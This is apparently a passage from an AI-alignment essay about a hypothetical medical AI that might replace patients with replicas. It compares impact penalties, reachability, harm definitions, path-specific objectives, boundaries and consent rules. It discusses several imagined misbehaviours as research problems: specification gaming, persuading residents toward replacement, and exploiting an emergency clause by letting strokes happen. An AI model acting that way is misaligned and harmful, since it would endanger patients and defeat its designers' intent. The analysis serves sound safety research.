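Yudkowsky doubted that this would prevent extreme results. An AI that had seen fresh and stale burritos might try to make one with no trace of staleness, far fresher than any it had seen. Or it might learn how people classify burritos and then make a strange object whose appearance somehow convinces them it is a burrito. He allowed that considering enough hypotheses might produce conservatism in practice.

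### Whether an AI already knows what we mean

Modern language models train on a vast amount of human writing, including novels, obituaries and arguments about teleporters, so they don't have to learn about survival from a set of medical histories. Such a model could easily predict that the residents would be horrified by the plan to scan and destroy them, so it may seem unnecessary to teach it what we mean by keeping people alive.

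However, a system can predict that people will object to a plan and carry it out anyway, just as a con man can know what his customers think they are buying and still cheat them. If training rewards a system whenever its patients pass a check-up, the system might come to aim at successful check-ups and use its understanding of people to obtain them. Without a machine that could build replicas of the patients, it might behave the same way as a system that cared about the patients themselves.

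The objection still has some force. Designers could tell a language model to do what the residents would approve of, and it would understand the instruction far better than a system trained only on labels. It wouldn't need the right theory of personal identity. If it was motivated to follow the instruction, it would only need to know that people disagree about replicas and that hardly anyone would agree to the destruction of the whole town, and it could then stop and ask.

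Tests of language models on this subject mostly record their stated opinions. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal forum post from January 2025, asked five models how they would answer the survey's questions if they had opinions. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 chose survival for the teletransporter, and GPT-4o chose death. The philosophers surveyed had leaned slightly toward death. All five models favoured a psychological view of personal identity. The post gives only one answer per model, so it doesn't show how stable the answers were.

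Six newer models mostly reached the opposite conclusion in Opper's *Does the teleporter kill you or are you the same person afterwards*, where they chose between "killed" and "same person". Four chose "killed" at first. Sonar Pro joined them after reading the other models' arguments, which left only Grok 4.1 Fast choosing "same person". Sonar Pro's stated reason was that a machine that failed to destroy the original would leave two people, who couldn't both be the traveller.

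The two tests worded the question differently, and only the second showed the models one another's arguments, so these results don't show that newer models have changed their view. Sonar Pro's switch does suggest that a model's answer can depend on what it has just read.

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) tested whether models can reproduce the disagreement among philosophers. That ability matters more for a system that has to know when to ask. Shi and Haupt gave seven models the professional profiles of 277 real philosophers and had the models answer 100 survey questions as each philosopher would. On a scale from 0 (rejecting a position) to 1 (accepting it), the real philosophers' answers to a question had an average variance of 0.062. The models' variances ranged from 0.026 for GPT-5.1 to 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the real answers had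 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance.

The comparison is imperfect because the philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions, while the models gave usable answers to between 36% and 70%. The averages also cover many subjects besides personal identity. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports a similar result. The philosopher David Freeborn gave the 2020 survey to a variety of models and found that they often agreed with one another where philosophers disagree. If models underestimate disagreement about replicas in the same way, a system that relied on its own estimate of what people think would stop to ask too rarely.

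Freeborn also warns against calling the models' answers beliefs, because models often play a role and may change their answers under pressure. For *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) asked eight models 42 questions about human nature, morality and reality, sometimes after a one-sentence instruction about the model's role. Telling a model that it was a tax accountant changed more of its answers than telling it that it was a philosopher, and telling it that it helped clients evade taxes changed the most. Both tax roles moved the answers toward a more human-centred view of the natural world. If a sentence about taxes can change a model's answers about nature, its survey answers about teletransportation are weak evidence of what it would do while running a hospital.

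Other tests are about the models' own identity. *Models differ in identity propensities* had 15 models rate possible switches between seven descriptions of what they are, with ten trials for each combination. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) uses criteria from Parfit and other philosophers to vary what a model's "I" refers to, and measures what changes. But a model's attitude to its own replacement may have little to do with how it would treat a patient.

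No published test appears to have made a language model choose between treating a patient and replacing her. Researchers could run one in a simulated hospital. They would tell a model to make a patient healthy, give it access to a machine that builds replicas, and vary how much using the machine would save. Separately, they would ask the same model whether the patient would survive being replaced and whether she would have agreed to it. If the model answered no to both questions but still ordered the replica when the saving was large enough, it would have known what the instruction meant without being motivated to follow it.

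## Rules meant to exclude replacement, tested on every case

The history goal depends on a list of permitted processes, which designers would have to write before anyone knew what future medicine would need. AI safety researchers have proposed more general rules that might serve the same purpose. Some penalize a system for changing the world or harming people. Others give it no credit for results it achieves by certain means, or forbid it to enter a person's body without permission. A useful rule has to stop the town's system from replacing people without their consent, but still let doctors anaesthetize patients, stop their circulation during surgery and give them new organs.

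### Penalties for side effects

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, observe that the goal "cure this person's cancer" is compatible with killing her and destroying all her cells. They propose keeping such simple goals and subtracting a penalty for changing the world:

U = u − μR

Here u is the AI's score on its goal, R measures the AI's impact compared with a world in which it was never switched on, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. In the set-up, the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so the AI can estimate what would have happened if the signal had failed.

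Any action eventually moves atoms everywhere, so Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world by billions of chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. Worlds with the same values count as the same world. One version of the penalty is the largest gap that the AI's presence makes in the probability of any such description V:

R = max |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|

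This would weigh heavily against storing the town for ten years, because an empty town has no food sales, little electricity use and no births. But swapping the teacher for a healthy copy overnight changes hardly any of the variables, perhaps fewer than surgery, which takes staff, drugs and weeks away from school. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something useful. The swap could then be the first cure the AI chooses.

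They also suggest counting an event as low-impact if nobody could later detect it, such as the life of a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace. That definition would give the system a reason to replace the teacher secretly.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalize an agent for putting states of the world out of reach. Let reach(s, x) be the highest expected value of γⁿ that any policy can achieve, where n is the number of steps it takes to get from state s to state x and γ is at most 1. If s′ is the baseline state, the penalty for being in s is the average, over all states x, of

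max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

With γ = 1, only the chance of ever reaching x matters. Scanning and destroying a resident then incurs no penalty if her record is safe and the assembler works, because every state that includes her is still reachable. If instead γ is 0.99, each step is a day and rebuilding her takes one day, every state that includes her is a day further away, so its reachability falls by 1%. If she died without a record, it would fall by 100%. The penalty for storing her is therefore a hundredth of the penalty for losing her, and the saving on her upkeep could easily outweigh it.

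This result depends on what counts as the same state. Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. If such a room had a machine that rebuilt broken vases, breaking one would incur no lasting penalty. Designers could add the origin of each body to the description of a state, and then no state containing the original engineer would be reachable after the scanner destroyed her. But they would have to supply that distinction themselves, and the penalty was meant to work without a list of everything they value.

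In *AI Safety*, a blog post about the method, Krakovna (2018) accepts that people may care about some effects that don't reduce future options. According to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a related penalty, which tracks how well the agent could still pursue a range of other goals, also "only lightly penalizes easily reversible actions".

The choice of baseline can also cause problems. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, the agent tried to prevent changes it hadn't caused. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent took the sushi away because eating it is irreversible. Growing up is also irreversible, so a system with this baseline would have a reason to scan every child on its first day of operation. The scan of a six-year-old would make it possible to recreate the six-year-old after the child had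 grown up.

Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. In a gridworld where the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, some versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because it would have broken without them. Similarly, the system might cure the teacher's tumour, collect its reward and then let her die, because she would have died without it. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of these proposals, Naiff and Goel (2023) note that undoing one's effects is sometimes right, as when a robot closes the door behind it on the way to the shops.

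The stepwise baseline compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Agents using it avoided both kinds of behaviour in the gridworlds, but Krakovna and colleagues give an example where it fails. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

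A patient under circulatory arrest is in the same position. She would soon be dead if the system did nothing, so destroying her at that point incurs only a small penalty. Stopping her circulation incurs a large one, because the penalty is calculated as if the system will do nothing afterwards. The rule therefore discourages starting the operation but does little to protect the patient once it has begun.

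Naiff and Goel doubt that anyone can measure impact without specifying what matters to people. They describe an AI whose work slightly unbalances the Earth and so shifts the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing everyone would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

### Definitions of harm

Suppose a disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Drug A cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Drug B cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Four in five patients survive with either drug, but doctors prefer drug A because it never kills anyone who would have lived. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this preference into a formula. The harm of an action is the expected value of

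max(0, U(default action) − U(action taken))

where U is the patient's utility and the default action is whatever the designers compare with, such as no treatment. Half of the patients whom drug B kills would have recovered anyway, so its expected harm is 0.1, and drug A's is zero. A harm-averse agent maximizes U − λh, where h is the harm and λ is a positive number.

Suppose the default is now the teacher's surgery, with the earlier success rates of 80% for surgery and 99.9% for the replica machine. If U is 1 whenever a healthy woman matching her is alive at the end, the machine counts as harming her only when it fails and surgery would have worked. If the two outcomes are independent, the expected harm is 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008, and the system prefers the machine unless λ is above about 249.

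If U is 1 only when her own body is alive and healthy, the machine always scores 0 and its expected harm is 0.8. The utility function alone then makes the machine the worse choice, even when λ is zero and the harm term has no effect.

The harm term is more useful if the designers count the replica as a second person. Suppose the system kills the engineer and builds a replica, and each life is worth one point. Richens and colleagues prove that the change in expected utility equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm, so an ordinary optimizer scores this exchange the same as leaving the engineer alone. With any λ above zero, leaving the engineer alone scores higher. The designers would have to extend the formula to several people and treat coming into existence as a benefit, but the result would improve on the headcount goal.

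Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to the use of a default action. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug, the doctor has harmed her. But if following the guidelines is the default action, the formula implies that the doctor did not harm her. Similarly, if hospitals adopted replacing patients with replicas as their standard cure for tumours, replacement could become the default action, and the formula would then imply that it harms nobody.

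Beckers and colleagues use a default utility d instead. An action harms someone if it leads to an outcome o that meets two conditions:

- u(o) < d.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused o rather than an outcome that was better for her.

Their test for causation lets us hold some facts fixed while we imagine the alternative. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, but in fact it didn't. If we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

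Parfit's traveller on the branch line is similarly doomed, since his heart will fail within days. He will be dead at T whether or not the system shoots him first, so Richens and colleagues' basic formula gives zero harm if the default is to leave him alone and only his state at T matters. Their more complicated version for such cases follows particular causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that it doesn't explain the choice of paths. Beckers and colleagues' own test counts the shooting as harm, because the traveller would have lived if the system hadn't shot him and his heart hadn't failed.

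That verdict assumes that the traveller's utility depends on his own body. If it depends on whether someone matching him is alive, his utility on Mars is high and nobody has harmed him. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that a verdict depends on the utility function and the default, and they regard this as a strength. When people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient by ending her life to stop great pain, the definition shows that they disagree about the default. This helps a court that has to settle such a dispute, but a system that has to act soon needs a verdict.

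Whether an act counts as strict harm also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that steers into a fence and injures its driver to avoid a worse collision. They call this harm but not strict harm, because doing nothing would have been worse for him. The driver replies that the car could have alerted him. Adding that option makes the harm strict, if he really could have avoided the crash. The same problem arises if a patient will die in agony tonight and the system's model contains only two options, leaving her alone or destroying her painlessly and building a copy. Destroying her isn't strict harm in that model, but it becomes strict harm if surgery is added as an option.

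### Routes that earn no credit

A system that prefers replicas does so because building them improves its score, so designers could try to remove the credit instead of penalizing the act. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let designers mark part of the world as "delicate" and train an agent to ignore any gain that comes from changing it. If Z is the delicate part, the agent scores an action a as

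U(a, Z as it would be under a default action)

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is designated as delicate, the agent calculates its rewards as if they were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path.

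If the designers marked the teacher's body as delicate, the system would calculate as if her tumour were still there whatever it did, so a successful operation would earn no credit. The system would also lose its reason to protect her from accidents. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for things that are robust to accidental interference. They compare such things to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives use as a mallet. A person's body is much easier to damage by accident.

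A better choice is to let Z be the set of living people who come out of the assembler. Under the default action no such people exist, so the system scores every plan as if no replica will ever wake up. Destroying the teacher and building a copy then counts as killing her, whereas surgery gets full credit because it works through her own living processes. Even a system with the likeness goal scores the plans this way, because without replicas nobody else matches the teacher.

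*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) supports this with a theorem about causal diagrams. An agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Cutting the path that runs through replicas therefore removes the intention to build them to raise the score, though the system might still produce some as a by-product.

By-products matter here because the agent plans from whatever situation it is in, including one it caused by accident. Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. Once the person was in the river, it took the short path. Similarly, if the engineer asks to use the New Scanner and a replica wakes up on Mars, the system plans its next step from a world that includes the replica. Under the likeness goal, it is then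 free to let the engineer's damaged heart fail, as before.

The rule also allows the nightly repairs to the teacher's brain. Each piece of new tissue joins a living body and keeps it healthy, which is the kind of route the designers meant to allow. These effects are also difficult to calculate. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single step, experiments can't identify them without further assumptions, so designers would need a good simulation of what would have happened otherwise.

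### Boundaries around bodies

The AI researcher Andrew Critch defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions, such as the separation that skin makes between the inside of a body and the outside. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* collects this and related proposals. Critch's formal version, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, is an approximate directed Markov blanket, a set of variables through which nearly all influence between the inside and the outside has to pass. He measures intrusion at each moment t by

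I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

where V is the person's inside, A is the part of the boundary that acts on the world, P is the part that takes things in, and E is the environment. The formula gives the information that the environment carries about her next state and actions beyond what her own present state and intake already reveal. Ordinary seeing and eating add little, because they pass through P. A machine that takes her apart adds a great deal.

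A rule against such intrusions applies to a single event at a single time. A system can obey it without knowing whether the woman who wakes up on Mars is the engineer, because the rule forbids destroying the body on Earth no matter who wakes up later. It also forbids opening the teacher's skull every night, so it excludes replacement in all five cases.

But the rule also forbids an anaesthetist's injection and a surgeon's incision. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, gives the example of surgery himself in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*. A patient may agree to let a surgeon cut out a tumour, but an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation. Dalrymple thinks Critch's boundary protocols, which would let people open their boundaries to others, would be strictly better than boundaries alone, but he doesn't yet see how to work out the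 mathematics.

The rule also doesn't require anyone to look after people. According to an explanation of Dalrymple's plan quoted in the compilation, boundary rules could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because a cancer grows inside the boundary. One commenter on the compilation imagines an AI that runs the economy until people can no longer manage without it, then stops. Everyone dies, though the AI never crossed a boundary. The reply is that breaking an agreement to support people would be a kind of theft, which extends the idea of a boundary far beyond skin. Dalrymple agrees that safety has other requirements, such as clean air and water.

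Following a boundary over time raises the old difficulty again. A blanket drawn around fixed regions of space doesn't move with the engineer, but if the system tracks a pattern instead, it might find her boundary intact on Mars.

### Consent, and consent that the system has shaped

Dalrymple's surgical patient needs a way to give permission. Informed consent usually requires a person to be able to make the decision, understand what the procedure involves and agree without pressure. The rule would let the system do to a person's body only what she has agreed to in this way.

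Consent is the only rule here that lets people with different views of survival act on their own views. An engineer who thinks she would wake up on Mars can use the machine, and a colleague who thinks it would kill him can take the ship. Under the history goal, both would go by ship.

The rule has to specify whose consent counts. After the New Scanner has run, the man on Mars remembers pressing the button and may say that he agreed to everything. He can't consent for the man on Earth, who wants to go on living. If the system could accept consent from anyone who matched the teacher, it could build a copy of her, edit the copy to favour replacement, and ask the copy. Consent has to come from the person whose body the plan would affect, before the plan begins, and she must be free to change her mind.

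Consent also has to cover the whole course of treatment. The teacher might agree each evening to that night's repair to her brain, but refuse if the consent form described the end result of all the repairs.

A man who arrives unconscious with a torn aorta needs an operation at once but can't consent to it. Doctors normally treat such patients on the assumption that they would agree. If a system were allowed to assume that he would also agree to be replaced by a replica, it would have to predict his views on personal identity, and language models have tended to underestimate how much people disagree.

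The hardest problem arises when the system influences the answer. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 residents would agree to storage after reading a neutral leaflet. The system talks to the residents every day for a year, and at the end 4,500 agree. Nobody has threatened or lied to them, and they understand the procedure. Some may have read Parfit and found him convincing, and they may be right. It would be odd to say that none of them has consented. But the designers should worry, because the system gained from every change of mind and so would have looked for whatever persuaded people, whether or not it was a good argument.

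Path-specific objectives suit this problem much better than they suit problems about bodies, because Farquhar and colleagues designed them partly to stop systems from manipulating people's preferences. If the residents' opinions are the delicate part, the system scores each plan using the answers they would have given under a default policy. If 100 residents would have agreed under that policy, the system counts 100 agreements whatever it tells them, so it gains nothing by persuading the rest.

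They offer designers three ways to estimate what people would have thought: simulate a trustworthy default policy, forecast how opinions usually change, or use the opinions people had at the start. The last is the simplest, but over a long period it would hold a woman of seventy to what she thought at thirty.

They tested all three in a simulation of a service that recommends articles to ten types of user, who become more interested in whatever they see. Each method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but none stopped it. Preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. The town might change in the same way without any persuasion. After enough people had come back from Mars and talked cheerfully about the trip, their neighbours would worry less about it.

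The designers could therefore let the system replace a resident only if she agrees now and the best estimate is that she would have agreed without the system's influence. Using only the estimate would let the system replace someone who was refusing. Requiring both would turn away a few people whom the system has honestly convinced, though the default policy could include a conversation with an independent doctor, whose arguments would then count.

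### The rules and goals compared

The table assumes that patients have agreed to ordinary treatment and that nobody has agreed to replacement, so allowing a replacement is a mistake whichever theory of survival is true. In cases that involve a cure, the four goals include a condition on health. The history goal's list K includes all three medical procedures.

✓ = right verdict; P = wrongly permits; F = wrongly forbids; ? = depends on the wording

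| Goal or rule | Trip to Mars | Stored town | Copied, then killed | Healthy copy | Piece by piece | Anaesthesia | Circulatory arrest | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount goal | P | P | P | P | P | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Likeness goal | P | P | P | P | P | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Unbroken-life goal | ✓ | ✓ | P | P | P | ✓ | ? | ✓ |
| History goal | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | P | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Low impact | P | ✓ | P | P | P | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
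| Relative reachability | P | P | P | P | P | ✓ | ? | ✓ |
| Harm, utility follows likeness | P | P | P | P | P | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Harm, utility follows the body | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | P | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| No credit for replicas, with likeness goal | ✓ | ✓ | P | ✓ | P | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Boundary rule without permission | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | F | F | F |
| Informed consent | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ? | ✓ |

The two harm rules give the same verdicts as the likeness and history goals, because they take their utility functions from those goals. The boundary rule is the only one that gives the right verdict in all five cases, but it gives the wrong verdict on every medical procedure. The consent rule's verdict is uncertain for gradual replacement, because a patient may have agreed only to a single night's repair, and for circulatory arrest, because some patients arrive unconscious.

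The best combination starts with the history goal and the health condition, so that the system gets credit only for the health of the bodies people already have. It also needs a consent rule that covers whole courses of treatment and requires both the actual answer and the uninfluenced one. For patients who can't answer, an emergency clause allows only treatments on the list K. This combination gives the right verdict in every column of the table.

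Under the history goal, the system would lose a point if the engineer freely chose to use the machine, so it would have a reason to talk her out of going. To prevent this, the designers could freeze her entry at the score she would probably have earned by staying. They would also have to keep charging the system for her upkeep after she left. Otherwise, it would save money whenever someone left and would have a reason to make the trip as tempting as possible.

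An optimizer would probably turn next to the emergency clause, because it still gains from new brain tissue and unconscious patients can't refuse grafts. Suppose K allows grafts after a stroke, and the system uses each emergency to replace 5% of a patient's original brain. Twenty emergencies would replace all of it. The consent rule would forbid causing strokes, but the system could stop trying to prevent small ones, since a stroke it repairs before T doesn't lower its score.

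The designers could answer by limiting emergency treatment to what can't wait until the patient wakes up. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this kind of patching ends when people run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe. An obvious objection to this limit is that the system would do better if its patients took longer to wake up, and K already includes sedation.
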